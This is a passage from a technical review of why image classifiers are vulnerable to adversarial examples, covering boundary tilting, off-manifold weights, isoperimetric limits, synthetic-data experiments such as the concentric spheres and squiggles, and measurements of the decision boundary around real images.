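Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the nearest-centroid classifier, whose boundary runs halfway between the mean images of the two classes, at right angles to the line joining them. If the boundary is tilted by an angle δ about the midpoint, its distance from each mean is multiplied by cos δ. Tilting it along a direction in which the data hardly vary reduces accuracy only slightly. For example, the data might have a variance of 1 in the direction that separates the classes and one millionth in another direction. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees then changes the labels of only 0.2 per cent of the data, but brings the boundary more than six times closer to the means.

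The calculation shows that a tilted boundary can be accurate, but it doesn't explain why training would produce one. Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilt to overfitting. They trained linear support vector machines to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, using seven strengths of L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared weights. As the penalty weakened, the angle between the learned boundary and the nearest-centroid boundary grew from 4 to 83 degrees. Test error was lowest at an intermediate strength. With the three weakest penalties, training error approached zero, test error rose, and the adversarial perturbations became fainter and looked like random noise, as they do for deep networks.

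The boundary never tilted along directions in which the digits did not vary at all, because using those directions can't help a classifier fit its training data. The tilt in these experiments therefore came from slight variation in the data, which the classifier used to separate difficult training images. In the earlier two-dimensional example, by contrast, the data left the weight c completely free.

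Regularisation worked only when the classifier operated directly on pixels. Tanay and Griffin also tried whitening, which rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance. A regularised classifier trained on the whitened data had a test error of 1.5 per cent, but its adversarial examples were about 10⁻¹⁸ away from the original images. Whitening had magnified directions that contained little more than numerical error, so the penalty no longer discouraged the classifier from using them. Tanay and Griffin suspect that deep networks suffer from a non-linear form of tilting, but their mathematics covers only linear classifiers.

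### Weights that training never changes

A network can also have a tilted boundary because it started with one. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove this for a network with m hidden units and the output

N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ · max(wᵢ·x, 0).

The sign of N(x) decides the class. Each uᵢ is fixed at +1/√m or −1/√m. Training changes only the vectors wᵢ, whose entries start as random numbers with variance 1/d, where d is the number of inputs to the network. All the data lie in a subspace P, and ℓ independent directions are orthogonal to it.

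One step of gradient descent with step size η changes wᵢ to

wᵢ + η · uᵢ · Σⱼ aⱼ yⱼ xⱼ.

The sum runs over the training inputs xⱼ that activate unit i, yⱼ is the label (+1 or −1), and aⱼ is a positive number that shrinks as the network becomes more confident about xⱼ. Every term is a multiple of a training input, so the step lies in P. The weights can be split into two parts, wᵢ = pᵢ + qᵢ, with pᵢ in P and qᵢ orthogonal to it. Training changes pᵢ and leaves qᵢ at its random starting value. Since qᵢ·x = 0 for every x in P, qᵢ has no effect on the training loss or test accuracy.

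An attacker can leave P. If δ is orthogonal to P and too small to switch any unit on or off, then

N(x + δ) − N(x) = g·δ, where g is the sum of uᵢqᵢ over the active units.

With k active units, g typically has length √(kℓ/(md)). The first theorem guarantees that g has at least 71 per cent of this length with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). In CIFAR-10, 216 dimensions contain 95 per cent of the variance. If the images lay exactly in those dimensions and half the units were active, g would have length about 0.68. By the linear estimate, an input with output 1 would then be about 1.5 from the boundary. In Melamed and colleagues' scaling, where each value has a typical size of 1, the input would have length about 55.

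A steep slope does not prove that a small perturbation succeeds, because units can switch on or off along the way. A second theorem therefore constructs a perturbation from the qᵢ. Its direction is the same for every input, and its length is at most

8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ),

where k′ counts the active units whose uᵢ has the opposite sign to the output. The constants are too large for the bound to describe a real image classifier. In the CIFAR-sized example, with a quarter of the units in k′, the bound is about 47 times the output, almost the length of the input when the output is 1. The theorem also requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)·log(m²d), which permits no more than eight hidden units. Its value lies in how the quantities scale. As d grows, the length of an input grows like √d, while the output for the training points with the smallest leads grows much more slowly, so the perturbation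 becomes small by comparison.

Both remedies that Melamed and colleagues propose shrink the qᵢ. The first is to start with smaller weights. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 1/(d√2), the slope off the subspace is at most 1/√d, and by the linear estimate an input with an output of 1 needs an orthogonal perturbation about as long as itself. The second, L2 regularisation, shrinks the qᵢ gradually by multiplying every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where λ is the strength of the penalty. Training on the data rebuilds pᵢ but not qᵢ, so after T steps qᵢ has shrunk by a factor of (1 − ηλ)^T. If ηλ is 0.00005 and d is 3,072, matching the smaller starting weights takes about 87,000 steps.

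Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights on three-layer networks, using points on a 28-dimensional sphere in 784 dimensions and MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions. Dividing the first layer's starting weights by a larger factor increased the distance to the boundary for both unrestricted PGD attacks and attacks orthogonal to the data subspace. The distance for attacks within the subspace hardly changed, as the theory predicts.

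Among these proofs, this one comes closest to the idea that missing data cause adversarial examples. It applies to any number of training points, so more data from the same subspace would not change the qᵢ, and only data outside the subspace could correct them. The proof covers one trained layer and a flat subspace, whereas the dimpled manifold model is a similar claim about curved manifolds and deep networks.

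### Whether the starting weights fade

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) argue in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* that the starting weights should eventually stop mattering. Once a network classifies all its training data correctly, the usual losses still fall as its confidence rises, so the pᵢ grow without limit. The qᵢ stay the same size and become negligible by comparison. On this view, the vulnerability in Melamed and colleagues' theorem comes from large starting weights and from stopping after a finite number of steps.

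Real training always stops, though, and the fading may be very slow. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, study a network with two hidden units and two training points, at −1 and 1. The best boundary is at 0. After t steps, the boundary's position is roughly a constant left over from the starting weights, divided by trained weights that grow like ln t, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves its distance from 0. This model's inputs are one-dimensional, so it has no orthogonal directions, but in a larger network the qᵢ would fade just as slowly if the trained weights grew at the same rate.

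Haldar and colleagues also prove that a fully trained network can remain vulnerable off the manifold. Their data form low-dimensional clusters in a space with many more dimensions, and each cluster has a small random offset in every direction of that space. Training builds these offsets into the weights. If the offsets keep the same overall length while the codimension grows, the bound on the off-manifold perturbation levels off in L2 and falls to zero in L-infinity. In simulations, smaller starting weights or L2 regularisation made the networks only slightly more robust.

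Haldar and colleagues attribute this vulnerability to the codimension, but the proof also requires the offsets. All members of a cluster share the same offset in both training and test data, so the offset is a faint pattern that predicts the class. Without the offsets and the small measurement noise, the off-manifold weights would vanish at convergence. The theorem therefore supports the explanation that networks rely on faint predictive patterns at least as much as the explanation that data is missing.

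Gradient descent can also miss a robust solution that fits the training data. For data in k clusters, *Feature Averaging* (2024) constructs a robust two-layer network in which each hidden unit handles one cluster. Gradient descent instead converges to a network that is less robust by a factor proportional to √k, which is about ten for 100 clusters, ignoring the constant.

### Boundaries near most points in high dimensions

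Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, prove limits that hold for every classifier, including one trained on unlimited data. Suppose the classes are spread over the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, and a classifier assigns some class to at most half of that surface. A random member of the class is then either misclassified already or within a distance ε of an input with another label, with a probability of at least

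1 − V · √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

Here V is the highest density of the class relative to an even spread over the sphere, and distance runs along the surface.

The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, a result about how little boundary a region of a given size can have. Inputs with other labels cover at least half the sphere. Among regions that large, a hemisphere has the smallest neighbourhood, so it is the worst case for an attacker. On an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, a hemisphere and the strip within 0.1 of it make up 55 per cent of the surface. In 3,072 dimensions, a hemisphere and the strip within 0.05 of it make up at least 98.7 per cent. Each coordinate of a random point on that sphere is typically about 0.018 in magnitude, so nearly every point lies close to any given equator.

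Images occupy a cube instead of a sphere. For L2 perturbations in a cube, the corresponding probability is at least

1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε),

where U is the highest density of the class relative to an even spread over the cube. If U is 1, a perturbation of length 1 is enough for 99.97 per cent of the class, although the diagonal of a CIFAR-sized cube is 55. The same formula holds for L-infinity, where it is far weaker. At a budget of 8/255 it gives a negative number and so guarantees nothing.

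The number of dimensions does not appear in the L2 formula, but U can depend on it. If each of 3,072 pixel values varied evenly over only half its range, U would be 2³⁰⁷², and the formula would give no guarantee until ε reached about 18. That is roughly ten times the L2 size of an 8/255 change to every value. Even moderately concentrated classes can therefore make the bound uninformative at commonly used perturbation sizes.

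Shafahi and colleagues note that if the images of a class lie exactly on a low-dimensional manifold, the density is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. An attacker could first add random noise to spread the class over a positive volume, and then perturb the result, but if the noise were faint, the density would still be enormous. They also list other ways a classifier might resist attack. It could answer "don't know" over most of the cube, though an attacker could still push images into that region. Compressing images before classification might help if it did not make the classes much less concentrated. Adversarial perturbations might also exist but be too hard to compute.

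*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry that doesn't rule out robust classifiers for real images. Yang and colleagues' measurements of class separation support this view, provided that whole classes are as far apart as the sampled images. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies the same family of inequalities to networks with random weights, so it leaves open how training affects such networks.

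### What the proofs predict

These accounts disagree about which way perturbations should point, what happens when images gain pixels but no new content, and what would help.

| Source of vulnerability | Direction of the perturbation | Effect of extra pixels | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear behaviour | Along the signs of the weights | Weaker robustness in L-infinity, unless the lead grows equally | Less linear models, or adversarial training |
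| Boundary tilting | Where the data vary little | None by itself | L2 regularisation on pixel weights |
| Untrained starting weights | Orthogonal to the data, and the same for every input | Smaller perturbations relative to the image | Smaller starting weights or L2 regularisation |
| Cluster offsets | Off the manifold, along the offsets | Smaller perturbations in L-infinity | Adversarial training |
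| Concentration in high dimensions | No particular direction | None relative to the length of the image | None for fixed data, unless the classifier may decline to answer |

Shafahi and colleagues tested the effect of extra pixels by replacing every MNIST pixel with a square block of identical pixels. They prove that doubling the side of the image exactly doubles the L2 perturbation at which all classifiers must fail. For adversarially trained networks, the perturbations that fooled them also doubled in size when the images grew from 28 to 56 pixels a side, and doubled again at 112. Ordinary networks, however, became far more vulnerable as the images grew. The geometric limit had not changed relative to the image, so it cannot explain this increase in vulnerability, which Shafahi and colleagues attribute to the training process.

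Haldar and colleagues saw the same trend with photographs of dogs and churches. They trained networks on versions 64, 128 and 320 pixels wide, and all reached 99 per cent accuracy, but L-infinity attacks succeeded more easily at higher resolution. The estimated dimension of the data stayed near 30 throughout. These results fit the training-based accounts better than concentration, but they don't show that untrained weights are the cause. The networks were convolutional. They apply the same small filters across the whole image, so training on one part of an image also changes the weights that act on the others.

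Concentration may matter more when comparing different kinds of images. CIFAR-10 images and MNIST images enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have almost the same number of dimensions, but Shafahi and colleagues found the CIFAR-10 networks much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They suggest that photographs are less concentrated than digits, which would lower the limit on robustness for every classifier. But they did not measure U for either dataset, and photographs are also harder to classify.

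Salvatore and colleagues offer a different geometric account, based on the region of input space that a network confidently assigns to a class. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, samples from such a region spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions. In a simplified model where each region is an ellipsoid, the expected squared distance from a random point to the region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid gains dimensions. That is still a distance of about 7, while attacks on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks typically need about 0.15. Across 18 real networks, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional regions, as the account predicts, but the causation could run the other way, with adversarial training moving the boundary away from the images and shrinking the regions as a result.

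*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) also finds that attacks become easier as the number of dimensions rises. It leaves open whether this is mainly because of how data are distributed in high-dimensional space or how the networks are designed.

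## Experiments on artificial data where the true classes are known

Photographs are a poor test of these accounts because nobody can say exactly which images lie on the manifold of car pictures or when a distorted car stops being a car. Researchers who generate their own data know the manifold and the true class boundary, so they can check whether an adversarial example is still a possible input and determine its correct label. They can also draw as many training points as their computing resources allow.

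When the true boundary is known, researchers can also detect faulty attacks, whose failure on photographs could be mistaken for robustness. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell attacked an adversarially trained network on the two parallel squares described earlier, with an L2 budget of 1. FGSM moved points to halfway between the squares, where the boundary should be. PGD stopped short because the gradients on the squares were tiny and those just off them pointed partly sideways.

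### Two concentric spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), often cited by its earlier title, *Adversarial Spheres*, uses a problem with a very simple solution. Each input is a random point on one of two spheres centred on the origin in 500 dimensions. One class has radius 1 and the other 1.3, so a classifier only has to measure the input's length. At any point on a sphere, one direction leads off it, inwards or outwards, and the other 499 run along it. The gaps between training points therefore lie almost entirely along the sphere, which is the data manifold.

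The network had two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units and was trained on 50 million points, each used once. It classified 20 million new points without error. To look for errors that random sampling had missed, Gilmer and colleagues ran PGD with a different projection. After each step, they rescaled the point to its original length, which kept it on the same sphere and so left its correct label unchanged.

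The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. Two random points on that sphere are typically about 1.41 apart, as *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) notes, and the closest pair among 10,000 was 1.25 apart. But 0.18 is comparable to the distance between the classes, since even the best possible boundary, the sphere of radius 1.15, is only 0.15 from the inner sphere. The errors are surprising because they lie on the inner sphere itself, where 10 million random points had revealed none.

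Gilmer and colleagues also plotted flat slices through the origin. In a slice along two random directions, the boundary was close to the ideal circle. In a slice through two adversarial examples, the network assigned the whole outer circle to the inner class. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack eventually found no errors, but with 100, the average distance to an error settled at about 0.7.

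### Why random sampling misses the errors

A simpler network shows how errors can be so rare and yet so close. Its hidden units square their inputs, and its score can be written as

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² − 1,

where z is the input after a rotation, which leaves its length unchanged. A positive score means the outer sphere. The decision boundary is an ellipsoid, and the coefficients αᵢ set its width along each axis. At the point where axis i meets the inner sphere, the score is αᵢ − 1, so the network makes an error there if αᵢ exceeds 1. On the outer sphere the score is 1.69αᵢ − 1, so it makes an error if αᵢ is below about 0.59. The network is perfect exactly when all 500 coefficients lie between these limits.

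Suppose instead that half the coefficients are 1.2 and half are 0.4, so that every one is wrong. A random point on the inner sphere has about half its squared length in each group, so its score is about 0.6 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.2, which gives the correct answer. The answer is wrong only when more than three quarters of the squared length is in the 1.2 group. Fewer than one random point in a trillion meets that condition, but turning a typical point by 15 degrees, a distance of only 0.26, is enough to meet it. The errors on the inner sphere form one connected region, which shows that errors can be close to nearly every input and almost impossible to hit at random even when they are not in isolated pockets.

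When Gilmer and colleagues trained this network on 50 million points, all 500 coefficients were correct. When they trained it on 1 million points, used repeatedly, it again made no errors on 20 million random test points, but most of its coefficients were wrong. The paper gives two counts of wrong coefficients, 325 with an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰ and 394 with an estimated error rate of 10⁻¹¹. For this network, more data of the same kind removed the adversarial examples on the spheres.

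Training can also create such errors in a network that has none. Gilmer and colleagues set the coefficients to correct values and then continued training. The average loss on test points fell, but the worst loss rose, and after 1,000 steps the attack found errors again. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the network becomes more confident about typical points, even if a few coefficients leave the permitted range. The errors therefore did not arise only because training failed to find a correct solution.

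A network can make almost no errors even when it is too small to solve the problem. In 2,000 dimensions, a squaring network with half the hidden units it needed had estimated error rates of 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer one.

### Error rate and distance

Gilmer and colleagues proved a limit on how far away any classifier's errors can be. The proof relies on the same family of isoperimetric inequalities as Shafahi and colleagues' theorem, but it starts from μ, the share of the inner sphere that the classifier gets wrong. For a given μ, the average distance from a random point on the sphere to the nearest error is greatest when the errors form a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut.

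Each coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere in n dimensions is roughly normal with standard deviation 1/√n. A cap covering a share μ of the sphere therefore starts at a height of Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n above the equator, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Most points lie near the equator, so this height is roughly the greatest possible average distance to an error. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1 per cent limits the average distance to about 0.10. Doubling that limit requires an error rate of about one in 600,000.

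Gilmer and colleagues compared the limit with distances measured on 60 networks of three designs, trained on from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. The distances were close to the limit for all three designs, although one was the simple squaring network and another had eight layers and 29 million parameters. They conclude that, on this problem, the way to make a network more robust is to reduce its errors.

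The comparison could include only networks with enough errors to count in a million random points. The most accurate networks may fall further below the limit. An error rate of one in 10 million would allow an average distance of about 0.23. The first network's error rate was probably even lower, which would allow a larger distance, but its errors were 0.18 away.

The limit does not carry over to handwritten digits. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set that contains 1 per cent of MNIST images and is an average L2 distance of 6.59 from the test images. An ordinary network had a lower error rate, 0.7 per cent, but its errors were only 1.3 away. Digits vary far more in some directions than in others, so a small set of errors can be much farther from most images than it could be on a sphere. They also cite Mądry and colleagues' network, which had an error rate of 1.4 per cent and an estimated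 distance of 5.0, as evidence that robustness can improve without a lower test error rate. Gilmer and colleagues expected the true distance to be somewhat smaller, and Brendel and colleagues' 2019 attack later found far smaller distances. The constructed set is better evidence because it doesn't depend on any attack.

### Whether the spheres had enough training points

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell call these spheres under-sampled. They think the errors on the manifold occurred because the training points were too sparse to represent it.

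The training points do leave large gaps. It would take more than 10¹⁵⁰ of them to have one within 0.5 of every point on the inner sphere. With 25 million training points on each sphere, a typical new point on the outer sphere is about 1.6 from the nearest training point of its own class but only about 1.4 from the nearest one on the inner sphere. A nearest-neighbour classifier would therefore mislabel almost all of the outer sphere.

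Sparse sampling made errors possible, but whether a classifier made them depended on how it generalized between training points. The squaring network trained on just as many points as the ReLU network that failed, but it learned a perfect boundary because its form suited the problem. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* describes another solution, which links any two points closer than a threshold slightly above 1.41. Nearly all points on the inner sphere are then linked to one another, while points on the outer sphere are too far from everything to have links. A small perturbation doesn't change this pattern, so a classifier based on the links is nearly perfect even under attack.

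Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's own circles were sampled densely enough to rule out this problem, yet their networks became less robust as the codimension grew. They also plotted the decision boundary around circles lying in a plane in three-dimensional space. Away from the plane, where there was no training data, the boundary's shape varied with the optimiser and the length of training. The circles' extra coordinates are always zero, so they can't contain a faint pattern that predicts the class. In this task, a lack of data off the manifold is enough to leave a network vulnerable.

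### Letters: errors on and off the manifold

The sphere data left almost no room off the manifold, and the circle data had almost no gaps between training points along it. Stutz and colleagues measured errors both on and off the manifold in the same networks, using the letters described earlier. Each image has 784 pixels, but a letter in a given typeface varies only by six numbers, which set its position, shear, size and rotation.

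Stutz and colleagues trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images, five networks for each training set size, and attacked them in two ways. The ordinary attack was PGD with an L-infinity budget of 0.3. The on-manifold attack adjusted the six numbers and generated a new image from them.

As the training set grew, test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack fell together, which supports Stutz and colleagues' view that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary generalisation errors. The success rate of the ordinary attack hardly changed.

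With a budget as large as 0.3, the ordinary attack might succeed too often for its success rate to show a modest improvement. Stutz and colleagues partly address this with CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, where the average size of the perturbation didn't depend on test error either. But they had to approximate the manifold of faces with a generative model, and many of its on-manifold examples were not very realistic.

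Training on the on-manifold examples reduced test error, especially when there were few training images. Networks trained on ordinary adversarial examples needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many images to match the accuracy of networks trained on unperturbed letters. Stutz and colleagues attribute this to the extra task of learning to classify noise patterns that never occur on the manifold.

### Squiggles: 66 million training images

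A training set of 40,000 letters may still be too small to show what happens when data are plentiful. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, generated 66,355,200 images, about 55 times as many as in ImageNet's training set. Each 60 by 60 pixel image shows a curve, and the task is to tell whether the curve crosses itself. A program picks random settings for the curve, computes 100 points along it, checks for a crossing and renders the image. The image depends only on the 200 coordinates of those points, so the manifold of images has at most 200 dimensions in a pixel space of 3,600.

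A standard ResNet reached 98.75 per cent accuracy on new images, compared with 89.35 per cent when it trained on about 33,000 images. Its remaining mistakes were mostly on hard cases. Kindermans and Staats estimated how far the settings of each curve had to change before its true label changed. By this measure, 53 per cent of the misclassified curves were within 0.019 of the true boundary, compared with 6 per cent of curves in general.

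Ordinary attacks still worked. An L2 perturbation of 0.15, which is very hard to see, reduced accuracy to 12.86 per cent. The misclassified images were no closer to the true boundary than average, so many of the mistakes were obvious.

Kindermans and Staats then controlled for movement off the manifold in two ways. First, they attacked the settings of the curve instead of the pixels and recomputed the true label after each attack. They tried nine budgets, and the most damaging one left accuracy at 94.8 per cent. Larger budgets did less harm because big changes to the settings often produced a curve that was easier to classify. Distances between settings can't be compared with distances between pixels, but a small budget can't explain the attack's limited success.

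The second was to add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 to every pixel during training, which spreads the training data off the manifold in every direction. Accuracy under the same pixel attack of size 0.15 rose from about 13 per cent to 92.84 per cent. Most of the remaining errors were on difficult curves.

This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that training on random noise hardly protects an MNIST network, but the noise here is much larger relative to the attack. The noise added to the squiggles moves an image by about 4.8 in total but by about 0.08 along any one direction, so an attack of 0.15 is within two standard deviations of the training noise in that direction. In the MNIST test, noise of the same size per pixel as the attack moved an image along the attack's direction by only about one twenty-eighth of the attack's length.

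The noisy images are nearly always about 4.8 from the original image, so almost none lie within 0.15 of it, where the attack operates. Noise training therefore improves the network's interpolation by constraining it throughout the surrounding region, not by putting points into the gap that the attack used. The experiment can't separate this effect from a general smoothing of the network's output.

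Doubling the width and height of the images made this remedy less effective. Ordinary accuracy rose to 99.59 per cent and the on-manifold attack became even weaker. But when Kindermans and Staats doubled the pixel attack to 0.30, to keep the change per pixel the same, the noise-trained network's accuracy was 88.52 per cent, lower than on the smaller images.

### Varying the number of pixels

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, published in June 2026, examines the effect of resolution more broadly, but on images without a known manifold. Two of its three collections are photographs, one of vegetable seeds in 15 classes and one of food in 30. The third contains AI-generated pictures, to be classified by which of ten generators made them. The study used copies of every image shrunk to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, so the subject stayed the same while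 the number of input values rose from 12,288 to 480,000.

The study trained 192 networks. For each collection and resolution, it used four network designs, each in four versions: with no defence, with adversarial training, with JPEG compression and with a denoiser. A PGD attack with a practically unlimited budget took small steps and stopped at the first wrong answer. The table gives the perturbation size that was enough to make the most robust network at each resolution misclassify 90 per cent of images. The sizes are converted from the study's mean squared errors into more familiar units.

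| Images | Typical change per value at 64 pixels, in brightness levels | The same at 400 pixels | L2 length at 64 pixels | L2 length at 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 6.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The change to each value became smaller as the images grew, and the study concludes from this that higher resolution makes attacks easier. However, the total L2 length of the change rose, so the boundary was farther away in that norm. The length of the images themselves rose much more, about sixfold. Some undefended networks became more vulnerable by both measures. For a ResNet on the AI-generated pictures, the L2 length of the change fell from 0.29 to 0.16.

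One design, built on the image model CLIP, resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels before its network processes it. It too could be fooled by smaller changes per pixel at higher resolutions. The number of network inputs can't explain this trend, because it stayed the same. At higher resolutions, the attacker controls more values before the resizing, and the pictures contain more detail.

The study measured how tightly each class is packed by fitting a box around its images and many altered copies of them. The box's share of the input space shrank at least exponentially as the number of dimensions grew. Shafahi and colleagues' theorem assumes classes that are more spread out than these, so with these measurements it gives no guarantee at the perturbation sizes the attacks needed.

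Targeted attacks also became easier per pixel. The study proves that the relative difference in length between targeted and untargeted perturbations tends to zero as the number of dimensions grows, if classes are spread out and the classifier gives each class at least a fixed share of the input space. Its measurements contradict the first condition, but the difference still shrank for the photographs. Averaged over target classes, the targeted perturbation for seeds was 1.95 times as long as the untargeted one at 64 pixels and 1.50 times as long at 400. For food, the ratio fell from 1.89 to 1.62. For the AI-generated pictures, it fell from 1.86 at 64 pixels to 1.51 at 128, then rose to 1.97 at 400.

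### Which gaps the experiments isolate

The experiments with a known manifold differ mainly in how many directions lead off it.

| Data | Dimensions of the manifold | Dimensions of the input | Where the gaps are | What happens with plenty of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres | 499 | 500 | Almost all along the manifold | A suitable network makes no errors, but a ReLU network still does |
| Circles | 1 | 2 to 501 | Off the manifold | Attacks still succeed, more easily in high codimension |
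| Letters | 6 for a given typeface | 784 | Both | On-manifold errors decrease, but ordinary attacks succeed as often |
| Squiggles | At most 200 | 3,600 | Both | Few on-manifold errors remain, but ordinary attacks succeed |

More data from the same source reduces errors along the manifold, at a rate that depends on the classifier, but does little for errors off the manifold. For the latter, the noise experiment gives the most direct support for the idea that gaps between training points matter. The 2026 study does not isolate either kind of error, because it changes the number of directions off the manifold, the detail in the images and the attacker's freedom at once.

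Photographs are harder to interpret, partly because different lenses and compression methods leave faint marks. It is therefore often unclear whether a slightly altered photograph is off the manifold. Labels can be ambiguous too. Kindermans and Staats mention an ImageNet picture that prominently shows both a dog and a pile of cherries. They also note that noise training protected their networks much better than a similar method had protected networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and they don't expect noise training to scale indefinitely.

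Photographs may also contain faint patterns that predict the class. The circle data has no such patterns outside the plane of the circles, so the experiments show that a network can be vulnerable without them. They don't measure how much of the vulnerability on real images comes from these patterns.

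## Measurements of the boundary around real images

Researchers can measure where a trained network's decision boundary lies around a particular photograph without knowing the data manifold. A minimum-norm attack gives the distance to one nearby point on the boundary. Restricting the attack to chosen directions, or repeating it while excluding the directions already found, also gives some idea of the boundary's shape.

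### Fifty directions from each image

Paiton and colleagues mapped the boundary around 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class. For each image, they searched for the shortest L2 perturbation that changed the label, then repeatedly for the shortest one perpendicular to all those already found, until they had 50. Their optimiser kept pixel values between 0 and 1 throughout the search. Some earlier studies had built perpendicular directions and clipped the pixel values afterwards, which changes the angles between the directions. When Paiton and colleagues repeated one of those procedures on 100 MNIST images, no two of the clipped directions were still exactly perpendicular.

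They compared an ordinary ResNet with an adversarially trained ResNet of the same design, using an L2 budget of 0.5 for the training. The table shows how many images had a boundary crossing within a given L2 distance, converted from the accuracies they report.

| L2 distance | Ordinary network, 1st direction | Ordinary, 5th | Ordinary, 10th | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 5th | Adversarially trained, 10th |
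|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 17 | 12 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 92 | 89 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 28 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 85 | 81 |

On the ordinary network, 89 of the 100 images had a boundary crossing within 0.25 even in the tenth direction. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by about one brightness level. The distances kept growing up to the fiftieth direction, but more and more slowly, and the perturbations in that direction were still hard to see. On the adversarially trained network, the perturbations became noticeable at about the twentieth direction.

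A linear classifier could not produce this result. With ten classes, it has nine differences between the correct logit and the others, which can change along at most nine independent directions. Without pixel limits, the search would find no tenth crossing at any distance. The network's boundary must therefore bend around the image.

Also, if the data manifold has only about 20 dimensions near each image, most of the subspace spanned by the 50 directions must lead off it. The off-manifold explanation predicts this, but the support is weak because any method that collects 50 perpendicular directions would give the same result.

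To see how the distance to the boundary varies between these directions, Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random mixtures of the directions for each image and used a binary search to find the boundary along each mixture. The distance usually changed smoothly, but in a minority of cases the boundary was much farther away between two directions than along either one. For one image, the distance averaged only 0.093 over random mixtures of all 50 directions. These averages exclude crossings outside the permitted pixel range. On the ordinary network, as few as 40 per cent of the mixtures had a crossing within that range, so the boundary may be farther away along many of the others.

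Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with Szegedy and colleagues' isolated pockets. If the search had found 50 separate pockets around an image, a random mixture of the 50 directions would usually pass between them and meet no boundary nearby. The measurements don't show how far the misclassified region extends beyond each crossing, and they cover only 50 of the 3,072 dimensions.

### Curvature and volume

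The curvature of the boundary at a point, in a given direction, is one divided by the radius of the circle that best fits the boundary there. A flat boundary has zero curvature. Paiton and colleagues calculated curvature from the second derivatives of the logit difference. ReLU networks have no useful second derivatives, so the team trained networks with a smooth substitute for ReLU.

At every boundary point examined, the boundary bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. It bent more sharply within the subspaces found by the attack than within random ones, as expected if it stays close to the image in many perpendicular directions. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, both near adversarial examples and at boundary points between two test images. A much larger architecture gave similar distances and curvatures, so the training method mattered more than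 the architecture.

Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, estimated how much of the boundary lies near training images. Their method relies on the fact that a thin layer around a surface has a volume roughly equal to its thickness times the surface's area. They drew 100,000 random points in small boxes around training images and used FGSM to count how many lay within a tiny distance of the boundary. They did this for networks trained with different dropout rates on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images. In convolutional networks, the amount of boundary near the training data was smallest at or just below the dropout rate that gave the best test accuracy. Fully connected networks showed no such simple pattern.

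This is evidence more about ordinary accuracy than about adversarial examples. In the CIFAR-10 test on convolutional networks, a random point in one of the boxes is typically about 1.6 from the training image in L2, roughly ten times the distance a successful attack needs. Burfitt and colleagues were therefore measuring the boundary in the gaps between training points, and FGSM may have missed some of it.

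### Errors in random noise

Random noise offers a way to estimate boundary distance without an attack. Suppose an image lies at distance d from a flat boundary, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise at right angles to the boundary can carry the image across, and that part also has standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. The share of noisy copies that the network misclassifies is therefore μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ is the normal distribution function. Solving for the distance gives

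d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) starts from the fact that even a low error rate under heavy noise implies a very small adversarial perturbation. If the boundary is flat and a network gets 1 per cent of copies of an image wrong under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.1, the boundary is about 0.23 from the image. The noise itself moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 5.5, or 24 times as far. For the boundary to be 0.5 away, the error rate would have to fall to about one in 3.5 million.

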